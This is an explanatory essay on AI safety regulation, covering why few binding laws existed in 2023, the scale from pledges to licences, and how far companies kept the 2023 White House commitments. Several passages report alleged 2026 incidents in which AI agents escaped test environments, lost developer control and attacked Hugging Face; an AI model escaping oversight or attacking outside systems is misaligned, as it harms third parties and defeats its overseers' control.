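# Why few countries had AI safety laws in 2023, and the case for binding rules over voluntary commitments

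## What counts as broad and binding AI safety regulation

AI safety regulation consists of the legal duties that governments place on companies to prevent their AI systems from causing serious harm. At the end of 2023, almost no country had such duties in force for the companies that train the most capable systems. Governments relied on published principles and on promises from the companies, including eight commitments that leading firms made to the White House from July 2023. People have disagreed ever since about whether promises are enough, and part of the dispute is over what "AI regulation" means. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), a study of AI rules in five jurisdictions, points out that people apply the term both to the United Kingdom's "pro-innovation approach", which creates no legal requirements, and to the European Union's AI Act, which carries fines. Citizens who confuse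 the two may believe they have protections that do not exist.

### Frontier models and severe harms

These duties fall on developers, the companies that train a model, not on the many firms that build products on it or use it. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time, and it may have abilities that threaten public safety. A single model can draft letters, write software and answer questions about chemistry, and its developer cannot know in advance what each customer will ask of it.

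Capability is hard to define in a statute, so several laws use training compute to decide which developers they cover. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, by the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data, and then by six. A model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens would take about 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, below the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold in the 2023 US executive order. Developers can work out this figure before training starts, which makes it a convenient trigger for a legal duty. But it is only a rough measure of danger, because better methods can produce the same capability with fewer operations.

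Three kinds of severe harm recur in the debate. Misuse means that a person uses a model to do something they could not easily do alone, such as making a weapon or breaking into a computer network. The White House commitments covered testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and for cyber capabilities (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*). An accident is harm that nobody intends, which happens when a model fails where failure has serious consequences or does damage during an ordinary task. Loss of control means that a system acts against its developer's intentions and the developer cannot stop it or does not notice in time.

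A single event can fit more than one of these descriptions, and a safety rule need not settle which one applies. In July 2026 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) running on experimental OpenAI models reached the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, and that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these claims, but CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed cyberattacks by agents that escaped from test environments. California blames a flawed test environment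 and poor oversight rather than a "rogue" machine, which would make the event an accident caused by carelessness as much as a loss of control.

### Three tests

A law counts as broad AI safety regulation if it is binding, covers AI models across uses, and addresses severe harm from accident, misuse or loss of control.

Broad AI safety regulation must cover models across uses, not just in one sector. *The State of Global AI Regulation*, from the Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics, observes that New York's Local Law 144, on automated hiring tools, and the Illinois AI Video Interview Act both name AI expressly but apply to it only in employment. A hiring law applies to a frontier model when an employer uses it to sort applicants, but it does not govern how the developer trained the model or how the model might help someone attack a power grid.

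The regulation must also address severe harm, not only privacy, bias or content. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation applies to AI in every sector and can affect training itself, but it protects personal data. Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act and the UK's Equality Act protect people from discrimination. China's Interim Measures for generative AI come closer to qualifying. They are broad and binding, and they require developers to register models and carry out security assessments before public release, but *Comparing Apples to Oranges* describes the focus of China's AI rules as national security and control of online information. Under the Caremark standard in US company law, a court can hold directors liable if they set up no system for monitoring risks or ignore the one they have. This standard applies to every stage of AI development, but it also falls short because directors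 owe the duty to the company, so a catastrophe for outsiders counts only as a loss to the firm.

Finally, the rule must be binding. This means that a public authority sets the duty, the duty applies whether or not the company agrees, and a breach brings a penalty. Lawyers call such rules hard law, as opposed to soft law, which includes guidelines, declarations and voluntary codes. Wang and colleagues point out that a company can decline to join a soft law scheme, join and do nothing, or carry out only part of it, without penalty.

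A law would meet all three criteria if it required every developer above a compute threshold to test its models for weapons-related abilities and fined developers that did not.

### A scale of instruments

Governments have more to choose from than a promise or a law. The instruments run roughly from weak to strong:

| Instrument | Example | What follows if a developer ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of principles | OECD AI Principles; Bletchley Declaration (2023) | Criticism at most |
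| Company pledge | Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul, 2024) | Damage to reputation, and perhaps a claim of deception |
| Technical standard | AI Risk Management Framework of the US standards agency NIST | Nothing, unless a contract, court or law adopts the standard |
| Government-backed code | G7 code of conduct; Canada's voluntary code for generative AI | Official displeasure; more if a law refers to the code |
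| Reporting duty | Compute reports under the US order of 2023 | A breach of law for failing to report, none for an unsafe model |
| Enforceable safety standard | EU AI Act's checks on high-risk systems before sale | Fines, or an order to withdraw the product |
| Licence | Approval of new medicines | No lawful release at all |

Wang and colleagues class the pledges, the codes and the NIST framework as voluntary, while *Comparing Apples to Oranges* counts the 2023 order as binding because of its reporting duty. The legal line therefore falls between the fourth and fifth rows. The order within each group is less strict, because a precise technical standard that every large customer writes into its contracts can constrain a developer more than a vague government code. The two strongest instruments are what lawyers call *ex ante*, meaning that they impose conditions before any harm occurs. Liability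 is *ex post*, because it makes a company pay after harm has occurred. It has no natural place on the scale, since its strength depends on what an injured person can prove.

### Promises that a consumer agency can enforce

A pledge carries no penalty of its own, but a company that breaks one may still have broken consumer law. Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act outlaws "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". Private citizens cannot sue under it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection and competition agency, enforces it through its own hearings and in federal court, as the legal reference text *Statutory Authority and Laws Enforced* explains. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* defines deception as a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a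 reasonable consumer and is material, meaning that it matters to the consumer's choice. A developer's false claim to customers that it tests every model in a sealed environment could meet that definition.

According to MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises*, the FTC told firms that sell access to AI models to honour commitments to customers "regardless of how or where the commitment was made". That warning concerned the use of customer data, but a law-firm commentary, *Those AI commitments from the tech companies aren't just voluntary*, extends the reasoning to the companies' voluntary AI commitments. It argues that vague wording would not protect a company, because the FTC judges a statement by what an ordinary consumer takes it to mean. It also concedes that FTC enforcement is no substitute for legislation.

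In 2026 the agency began to use these powers on frontier developers. It opened an investigation in the summer and confirmed it on 30 September. In mid-October an FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over potential consumer protection violations (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Each demand ran to more than 50 pages. The FTC sought documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies (Curi, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, 2026). The marketing materials matter because a deception case compares what a company told the public with what it did. Strictly speaking, these were civil investigative demands, since the FTC's consumer protection bureau may not use subpoenas in such cases (FTC, 2025). The agency uses them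 to gather evidence, and they are not accusations of wrongdoing. On 26 October it also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and Anthropic warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models (Curi, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

Section 5 was written long before language models existed, and it does put real legal pressure on developers, but it makes a poor safety rule. A deception case depends on a claim the developer has made, so a developer that makes few promises faces little risk of one. Holland & Knight (2026) found that the FTC had narrowed its AI work to concrete misrepresentations and other clear violations of Section 5, and had moved away from broad theories that treat AI tools themselves as the problem. The ban on unfair practices doesn't depend on a promise, but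 it requires substantial injury to consumers that they could not reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. If an escaped agent attacks a firm's servers, that firm may not count as a consumer of the developer.

The penalty is also weaker than it looks. The FTC ordinarily responds to a first violation with an order to stop. It mainly fines companies that breach an existing order or knowingly do what it has already ruled unlawful in another case. Facebook's $5 billion penalty was for breaching an existing order, as the Congressional Research Service's *Unfair or Deceptive Acts or Practices (UDAP) Enforcement Authority* notes. State law can penalize companies sooner. California is seeking civil penalties in a suit alleging that OpenAI's assurances about its testing were misleading and that the company broke its own internal policies, as ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI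 development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026) reported on 16 November. If California wins, publishing a safety policy will have cost OpenAI money. Even so, a company can escape a pure deception claim over its future conduct by openly withdrawing the promise, and no safety standard prevents that.

### Other cases on the line

People who classify laws disagree about the reporting duty in the 2023 US order. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* treats it as an enforceable obligation. The Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics described the order as an attempt to steer companies towards voluntary standards, with only modest results to be expected. Each description fits a different part of the order. Developers had to report, but a developer that fully reported a dangerous model had complied. Such a duty therefore passes the third test only as a rule about information, not about safety. It can still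 be worth having, because a government that learns of a danger may be able to act under some other power.

A voluntary code can also gain legal weight from a statute. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, for example, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signing is optional, but the Act's duties still apply to developers who refuse, and they must show compliance by other means. The code would be only a pledge without the Act, but the arrangement as a whole counts as binding because developers can choose only how they show compliance.

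Pressure to sign is harder to assess. Six companies signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits, on 29 September 2026, and the FTC confirmed its investigation the next day. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) drew attention to this sequence, but the timing does not prove that one event caused the other. If a company does sign because it fears something worse, the threat has made it riskier to refuse, but it does not make it riskier to break the pledge a year later unless the government is still watching and willing to act. A pledge signed under threat therefore remains voluntary by the third test, and its force depends on the continued attention of the officials who made the threat.

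### The parts of bindingness

These cases are hard to classify because "binding" covers several properties, and a rule can have some without the others. One is whom the rule covers. A compute threshold applies to every developer above it, including those that would never volunteer, while a pledge applies only to its signatories and sometimes only to some of their models. The first White House commitments, for example, applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market.

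Laws also differ in who checks compliance. The White House commitments had no monitoring mechanism, which Wang and colleagues call a key design flaw. A law can assign the job to an existing agency, a new one or outside auditors. If it relies on companies to report their own compliance instead, it may be legally binding but have little practical effect.

The consequences of a breach can range from embarrassment to a fine, a criminal charge or a court order that halts a model's development. The size of a fine also matters, because a developer that expects to earn billions from an early release may treat a small one as a business expense.

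The last criterion is who can change the rule. A company can rewrite its own policy whenever it likes, an agency can usually amend a regulation only after public consultation, and a legislature must vote to change a statute. A rule with legal force can still be less durable than a voluntary commitment. President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order, including its reporting duty, on the first day of his second term in January 2025, but nobody undid the voluntary commitments that the same companies had made to the previous administration.

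## The law at the end of 2023 and why there was so little of it

On 31 December 2023, no major government had a law in force that bound frontier developers, covered models across their different uses and addressed severe harm. Governments had written a great deal about AI that year, but the texts that dealt with catastrophic harm put no safety duty on any developer. China's rules on generative AI did bind companies, but they dealt mainly with the content of chatbots' answers.

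| Instrument | Binding on developers? | Across uses? | Severe harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act | Not yet; a political deal awaiting formal votes | Yes | Yes, for the most powerful models |
| China: Interim Measures for generative AI | Yes, from 15 August 2023 | Services for the public only | Marginally; mostly content |
| United States: Executive Order 14110 | A duty to report, due by late January 2024 | Yes, above a compute threshold | Yes, but only as a subject of reports |
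| United Kingdom: white paper | No | Yes | As a risk for government to monitor |
| Canada: Bill C-27 | No; still in committee | "High-impact" systems in the private sector | Partly |
| Canada: voluntary code | No | General-purpose generative systems | Partly |
| G7 code of conduct | No | Yes | Yes |
| Bletchley Declaration | No | Yes | Yes |

### The European Union's unfinished deal

The European Union came closest. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, had proposed an AI Act in April 2021, and negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a deal on 8 December 2023, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Council and EP reach agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023). According to the European Parliament's press release on the deal, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" would have to evaluate their models,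 subject them to deliberate attacks, reduce the risks they found and report serious incidents to the Commission. Fines under the Act would range from €7.5 million or 1.5% of worldwide turnover to €35 million or 7%. Such a law would pass all three tests. But Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, still had to adopt the text, so developers had no obligations under it yet.

The rules for general-purpose models had nearly been dropped a few weeks earlier. The 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by the risk of their use. That worked for a credit-scoring tool, which has one use, but a general-purpose model has thousands. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the negotiators had to decide how the law would cover such models. ITPro's *France, Germany, and Italy align themselves on AI regulation* reported that they settled on tiers, with stricter controls for the most powerful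 models.

In November 2023 Italy, France and Germany, three of the largest member states, rejected that solution. Their joint paper for the negotiations, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), argues that the risks lie in the application of AI and not in the technology itself. The three governments opposed both the tiers and any "un-tested norms" for foundation models (another name for general-purpose models), and asked instead for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct".

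The mandatory part was small. Each developer would have to publish a model card, which describes what a model can do and where it fails. The card might give the number of parameters, the intended use, and the results of bias studies and red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. A governance body could check the cards, but nobody would face sanctions at first. The EU might set up a system of sanctions later, and only if developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules during an observation period and failed to correct the breaches. It would also have to carry out a further impact assessment first. A duty with no penalty fails the test for a binding rule. Like the American reporting duty, this one would also have required developers only to disclose information, not to make their models safe.

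Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models* called the paper a U-turn, and Euronews' *EU AI Act* (2023), carrying a Reuters report, said disagreements among member states had threatened to derail the Act. Parliament wanted rules for foundation models and largely got them. The December deal kept the duties for the most powerful models and gave codes of practice a smaller role, as a way for developers to comply until the EU publishes formal standards.

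### China's rules for public chatbots

China introduced the world's first binding rules written specifically for generative AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published a draft in April 2023, took comments for a month and issued the final rules with six other state bodies in July. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) took effect on 15 August.

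The Measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. They cover every sector, but they exempt companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. A Chinese developer could therefore train the most capable model in the country and use it internally without being subject to them. Among the services covered, only those "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities.

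The drafters' concerns show in Article 4, which requires providers to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and bans content that incites subversion or separatism, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or spreads false information. Other articles cover discrimination, personal data, intellectual property and labels on synthetic images. Penalties come mostly from older laws on cybersecurity and data. Where those laws set no penalty, officials can issue warnings, order corrections and suspend a service.

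Some of this concerns safety in the sense of severe harm. Providers must not endanger the physical well-being of others. If they discover that a user is doing something illegal with the service, they must report it and act, for instance by suspending the account. A provider whose chatbot helped someone build a bomb would presumably be in breach. But the Measures don't require providers to find out before release whether a model could help with a weapon or a cyberattack, and they don't address models that escape their developer's control. The Measures are therefore binding but fall short on the other two tests.

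### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Most of it was instructions to the government itself. In *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, Harris and Jaikaran (2024) count more than 100 actions for over 50 federal bodies. The duty it placed on developers rested on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence.

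*Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Secretary of Commerce to require companies to report on "dual-use foundation models". The definition covers general-purpose models that could make it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. Few official texts of the time described severe harm so precisely. Companies had to report their training plans, who held the model's weights (its learned parameters), how they protected those weights, and how the model performed in red-team tests.

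Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10<sup>23</sup>, a thousand times lower. Owners of large computing clusters also had to report any cluster with a theoretical peak of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. At peak speed, such a cluster would reach the main model threshold in 10<sup>26</sup> ÷ 10<sup>20</sup> = 10<sup>6</sup> seconds, or about twelve days. Real training runs reach only part of peak speed, and at 40% the run would take 29 days. The government would therefore learn of any single facility that could train a covered model within about a month.

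The reporting rules did not require a licence or approval before release, and they set no level of danger at which a developer had to stop. They did not clearly require tests either. NIST had 270 days to write guidance on red-teaming, and until then a company had to hand over the results of any relevant tests it had conducted. A company that had conducted none would have had no results to report. The Commerce Department had 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to impose the reporting duty, so it may not yet have applied to anyone at the end of 2023.

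The order was also open to legal challenge. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, argued that the Defense Production Act is meant for tangible supply and production crises and that Biden had stretched it into a power to regulate AI. No court had settled the question when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than fifteen months after it was signed.

### Britain, Canada and the international texts

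The UK Government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), a white paper (a formal statement of policy) published in March, based British policy on five principles: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and a right to contest decisions. Existing regulators were to apply them within their own sectors. The government planned no new AI regulator and, at first, no legislation. It expected to introduce a legal duty later, when parliamentary time allowed, but that duty would have required regulators to have "due regard" to the principles and put no obligation on developers.

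The Canadian government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022, as part of Bill C-27, to govern the private-sector AI systems with the greatest effect on health, safety and human rights. The House of Commons approved the bill in principle in April 2023 and sent it to a committee, where it remained at the end of the year. The Government of Canada's *Minister Champagne launches voluntary code of conduct* (2023) presented a code for generative AI in September as "a critical bridge" to the coming law. Companies that signed the code committed to assessing and reducing safety risks, including malicious use, testing for bias and securing their systems against attack.

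The bill died in January 2025 when the government ended the parliamentary session, and the code, which 51 organisations had signed by that March, became the main federal instrument, according to AI Governance Tracker's *Voluntary Code of Conduct*. The OECD (2026) still listed the code in its register of AI policies in July 2026.

Two international texts of that autumn dealt more directly with the dangers of frontier models. On 30 October, the day Biden signed his order, the G7 group of seven large advanced economies published a code of conduct named after the Hiroshima Process, the talks that produced it. The code lists eleven actions for developers. The first includes testing whether models could help with weapons or cyberattacks, copy themselves or train other models. It also covers the risk that one event could set off a chain reaction affecting an entire city. The code describes itself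 as voluntary guidance for use while governments work out more lasting rules.

Three days later, 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the EU had agreed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) at a summit in England. The declaration recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and encouraged developers to be open about their plans to measure and reduce such dangers. The signatories committed themselves to research, to policies suited to each country and to meeting again. Ten governments, the EU and a group of leading companies, but not China, backed a separate statement on government involvement in safety testing, *Safety Testing* (UK Government, 2023).

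The G7 offered its code as a stopgap until governments made firmer rules. Within three weeks, Italy, France and Germany, all G7 members, proposed it as a model for the codes of conduct they wanted instead of firmer rules.

### Counting laws

The number of bills made regulation look further along than it was. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024), a yearly survey from Stanford University, searched the laws of 128 countries for the words "artificial intelligence" and found 148 laws containing that phrase, passed in 32 countries between 2016 and 2023. Of these, 28 were passed in 2023, down from 39 the year before.

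Members of the US Congress proposed 181 AI-related bills in 2023, up from 88 in 2022, and one passed. State legislatures passed 38 of their 150 proposals, or about one in four. The comparison is slightly unfair to Congress because bills from 2023 could still pass until its session ended in January 2025, but the gap is too wide for that alone to explain.

The Index rated only two of the 28 laws it counted as highly relevant to AI and 18 as moderately relevant. The other eight merely mention it. One example it gives of a passing mention is a US spending act that encourages agencies to consider training workers in fields such as cybersecurity, energy and AI. Its example of a moderately relevant law is the US defence authorisation act for 2022, which has sections on AI for the military.

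Even a law that the Index rates highly isn't necessarily a safety law. The AI Training Act of 2022, which provides lessons on AI for federal employees, has a high rating. The bills of 2023 covered a similar range of subjects. The CREATE AI Act would have given researchers access to computing power, the Jobs of the Future Act would have ordered a study of employment, and the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act would have banned certain fake material about candidates. The bill closest to AI safety, the Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act, would have required a health official to assess whether AI could help someone develop a harmful biological agent. It addressed a severe harm but placed no duty on developers.

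More discussion of AI in legislatures did not lead to law either. Mentions of AI in legislative proceedings rose from 1,247 in 2022 to 2,175 in 2023 across the 80 countries that the Index examined. The United Kingdom had the most, with 405, but its government decided against legislation that year.

### Time and the power to act

Lack of time is the simplest explanation for the gap, and it partly explains the situation in the United States and Britain. ChatGPT was thirteen months old at the end of 2023, and legislatures seldom write a major law on a new technology that fast. Lack of time explains less about the EU, which had proposed its Act nineteen months before ChatGPT appeared, and Canada, which had introduced its bill five months before. Neither bill had become law. China, by contrast, went from a draft to final rules in about three months. In the EU, ChatGPT probably prolonged the work,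 because negotiators had to fit general-purpose models into a bill about uses of AI.

The number of people who had to agree explains much of the difference in speed. Chinese ministries issued the Interim Measures under existing laws, without a vote in the legislature. Biden needed only his own signature to issue his executive order. The EU needed the consent of its parliament and a qualified majority of 27 governments, and took 32 months to go from proposal to provisional deal. A US bill has to pass both chambers of Congress, which different parties controlled in 2023.

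Biden could act quickly because he used only powers that Congress had already granted, but this meant that a rule about AI models rested on a statute from the Korean War and that his successor could cancel it just as quickly. China's ministries, which also moved quickly, called their own rules "interim".

Britain does not fit this explanation, because its government could have passed a law in 2023 and chose not to. It had a majority in the House of Commons, and it praised Parliament's "reliable ability to introduce targeted measures" when new evidence appears.

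### Ignorance, and Sunak's two statements

The British prime minister gave his reasons in a speech on 26 October, a week before the Bletchley summit. *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023) begins with what sounds like an argument for regulation. Sunak said that the only people testing the safety of AI were the organisations developing it. They did not always understand what their models could become capable of, and they had incentives to compete to build the best models quickest. He concluded that the country should not rely on them "marking their own homework".

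He then said that Britain would not "rush to regulate", and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. He reconciled the two statements by promising that the government would check the models itself. It had put £100 million into a taskforce of experts, and would now set up the world's first AI Safety Institute to test new models for every kind of risk.

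This answers part of the problem he described. A public institute has no product to sell and can judge threats to national security better than a company can. But Sunak spoke of "privileged access" that the companies had granted in trust. He announced no power to demand it, so the companies could still choose whether to submit their models for testing. He also announced no power to hold back a model that failed.

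He was right that AI was poorly understood. The white paper had said that researchers disagreed about how foundation models work, what risks they pose and how much they can do, and the Bletchley signatories accepted that the most advanced capabilities were hard to predict. But officials in Brussels and Beijing wrote rules even though they knew no more than officials in London.

The governments that made rules did so by leaving the hard technical questions open. The EU deal would oblige developers to evaluate their models and reduce systemic risks, but would leave the methods to later standards and codes. Chinese officials concentrated on what a chatbot produces, which they can read without knowing how the model works. They also dropped an impossible requirement from their draft, which had told providers to ensure that their training data were true and accurate. The final text asks only for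 "effective measures" to make the data more so. The American order gave NIST until after the duty to report had begun to write its testing guidance. Lack of knowledge is a good explanation for vague or procedural rules, but it does not explain having no rules unless a government has some further reason to wait.

### Trust in older laws

Britain's existing regulators gave it such a reason. The UK Government argued that these regulators understood the risks in their own sectors, and that a chatbot that summarises an article should be treated differently from one that gives medical advice. This is sensible for many uses of AI, because a medicines regulator knows more about diagnosis than a new AI agency would.

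This approach works less well for the model itself, which exists before anyone has decided what to use it for. The white paper concedes that many AI risks do not fall neatly to one regulator and "could go unaddressed". The government proposed a central team to monitor risks across the economy, including threats to human existence and the misuse of AI in biology, and to suggest changes where no regulator was responsible. The team would have had no authority over developers.

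The EU had at least as much existing law to rely on. Italy, France and Germany called it a "comprehensive legal toolbox" in their paper, naming the data protection regulation, the Digital Services Act and the rules on terrorist content. The EU still legislated, and the three governments said they supported an AI Act in principle. China built new rules on its older laws. Confidence in existing law is therefore a plausible explanation for Britain, where it accompanied a wish to avoid new burdens on business, but it explains little elsewhere. The US government seems to have used an old statute more out of necessity than trust.

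### Investment, rivalry and lobbying

Nearly every government that considered AI rules in 2023 feared they would hurt innovation or make its companies less competitive. The British government wrote that "rigid and onerous" legislation could hold back innovation, and it saw freedom from EU law as a chance for Britain to become an "AI superpower". Sunak warned of losing control over AI, and in the same speech he boasted of Britain's tax regime for investors and of the AI companies that had chosen the country for their European headquarters. Italy, France and Germany wanted European companies to compete in "the global race of AI".

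China had the same fear, as the changes between the draft and final Measures show. The April draft covered more than services for the public and would have required a government safety review of each model. It also included fines of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), which The Decoder reported were gone by July. The final Measures give equal weight to development and security. Some Chinese legal scholars went further and argued that the greatest danger for the country was falling behind.

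This fear was present both in places that acted and in places that did not, so it cannot by itself explain why China had rules and Britain had none. It does explain how much governments required. China exempted research and business use, and the EU limited its heaviest duties to a small group of models.

The fear may also have been weaker in the EU as a whole because Europe had less to lose. Of the ten companies named in the statement on safety testing at Bletchley, only the French start-up Mistral came from an EU country, and strict rules for frontier models would have fallen mostly on American firms. If so, the strongest resistance should have come from member states with their own developers. France had Mistral and Germany had Aleph Alpha, but Italy also signed the paper and had no comparable company, so the explanation fits only partly.

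Critics blamed the companies. ANSA's *France, Germany, Italy must not undermine AI Act* (2023) reported that Agnès Callamard, the head of Amnesty International, had warned the three governments not to undermine the Act by "bowing to the tech industry's claims" that it would curb innovation. Others named Mistral and Aleph Alpha as the source of the pressure. They may well have been right, but the joint paper shows only that the governments and the companies wanted the same thing. A minister who hopes for a national champion could take that position without being lobbied. However much influence the lobbying had, it did not remove the duties from the December deal.

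Not all companies asked for less law. British firms complained to the government that the lack of rules across sectors caused uncertainty and could itself stifle innovation. In Canada, a business group called the Council of Canadian Innovators had been calling for the country to lead on AI regulation, but it said so while welcoming a voluntary code, and a company that asks for "regulation" may want something quite light. Lobbying is a good explanation for the pressure on particular clauses, but it does not easily explain the general lack of AI law, because the British government hardly needed persuading to hold off on legislating.

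### What the EU and China had that others lacked

Earlier regulatory work helps to distinguish the governments that acted from those that did not, which none of these explanations does. China had spent years building controls over online content, and its agencies were used to issuing new rules whenever a technology changed. The EU's bill on the risks of AI uses was already more than a year and a half old when ChatGPT appeared. Both governments fitted general-purpose models into projects they had begun for other reasons, and those reasons shaped the results. China wrote rules about political speech, and the EU added a chapter on powerful models to its bill late in the process.

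The efforts that began with the dangers of frontier models had no established regulator or half-finished statute to build on. They produced a declaration at Bletchley, a code from the G7, the White House commitments and a reporting duty based on existing defence law. This suggests that the fear of catastrophe was too new in 2023 to lead to a law on its own, though the inference rests on a handful of cases. A head start did not guarantee a law either, since Canada had an early bill and still failed to pass it.

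The EU has since turned its deal into a broad law, which the Council finally approved in 2024 (University of Barcelona, *Artificial intelligence (AI) act*). Canada's bill has lapsed, and the American order is no longer in force. In the United States, individual states, not Congress, have passed binding safety rules for frontier developers.

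## What AI companies promised and how far they kept it

AI companies made voluntary promises about much of what legislatures had left unregulated. Frontier developers did so in three main rounds: to the White House from July 2023, at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, and to the White House again in September 2026. Researchers have compared the first round with what the companies published about their own conduct, and have graded the safety policies that followed the second. The third round was barely two months old in early December 2026.

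### The eight commitments of 2023

Seven companies agreed to the White House commitments, a three-page document, in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September. Apple followed in July 2024, after launching its own AI product.

| Commitment | What the companies promised |
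|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | Have staff and independent experts attack new models to find dangers, including help with weapons or cyberattacks, control of physical systems, self-copying and bias |
| 2. Information sharing | Work towards sharing information about risks with other companies and governments, and join a forum on safety standards |
| 3. Security of model weights | Keep weights in a secure environment, limit access to staff who need it, and run a programme to detect insider threats |
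| 4. Outside reports of flaws | Reward people who find and report weaknesses |
| 5. Marking AI content | Develop watermarks or records of origin for AI-made sound and images, and tools to check them |
| 6. Public reporting | Publish models' capabilities, limits, suitable and unsuitable uses, and safety tests |
| 7. Research on societal risks | Empower trust and safety teams, advance safety research and privacy, and protect children |
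| 8. Society's greatest challenges | Support work on problems such as climate change and cancer, train workers, and help citizens understand AI |

Some of these promises, such as having a programme to detect insider threats, are specific enough for an outsider to recognise whether a company has kept them. Others, such as advancing privacy, have no obvious point at which a company has failed. The list also covers much besides severe harm, and the eighth commitment is closer to corporate philanthropy than to safety.

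The July promises applied only to "generative models that are overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the text named GPT-4, Claude 2 and a few others as examples of that frontier. The promises therefore did not cover a new model that was only as good as GPT-4. This limit made little sense for firms such as Adobe and Salesforce, which might never build a model stronger than that. In September the White House changed the wording to compare each new model with the company's own most advanced model, so even a model weaker than GPT-4 was covered if it was the best its company had made.

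The promise of expert red-teaming covered "major public releases". That phrase did not clearly include models that a company was still testing or used only internally, such as the experimental OpenAI models behind the attack on Hugging Face.

The companies said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. The document was therefore a stopgap, like the Canadian and G7 codes of the same year. The document did not specify which governments' regulations would count, so it is unclear whether the EU's AI Act or a state law has already ended some of the commitments.

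### How the companies scored

In August 2025 Wang and colleagues published the first full comparison of these promises with the companies' conduct. They divided the text of the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each a phrase from the original, and gave each of the 16 companies a one or a zero on every indicator.

The researchers used only documents that the companies themselves had made public by 31 December 2024, such as blog posts, research papers, model cards, usage policies and safety frameworks. They excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They used an AI search service to look for anything they had missed on each of the 480 questions. Two of them scored every question separately, recording a source and a quotation for each score. The two agreed on 363 questions, or 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement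 to the vague wording of the commitments.

The indicator "Empower trust and safety teams" is an example of how companies were scored. It comes from the seventh commitment, in which "Companies commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". The commitment does not define empowering, so the researchers wrote a two-part test. A company had to identify such a team, and its documents had to indicate that the team had adequate resources, the authority to deal with risks, or both. Google and Inflection passed because they had made trust and safety assessments part of their pre-launch process for models and had authorised their teams to use a full range of tools against malicious users. The other 14 companies received a zero.

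Because of that zero, OpenAI scored three out of four on the seventh commitment, or 75%. It missed four other indicators, so its total was 25 out of 30, or 83.3%. Publishing one more paragraph about its safety team's powers might have raised the total to 86.7%, even if the team had never used those powers.

The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, or four points, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off date. The averages differ widely between commitments:

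| Commitment | Indicators | Average score | Companies with zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% | 6 |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% | 0 |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% | 11 |
| Outside reports of flaws | 2 | 34% | 8 |
| Marking AI content | 4 | 92% | 1 |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% | 0 |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% | 0 |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | 5 |

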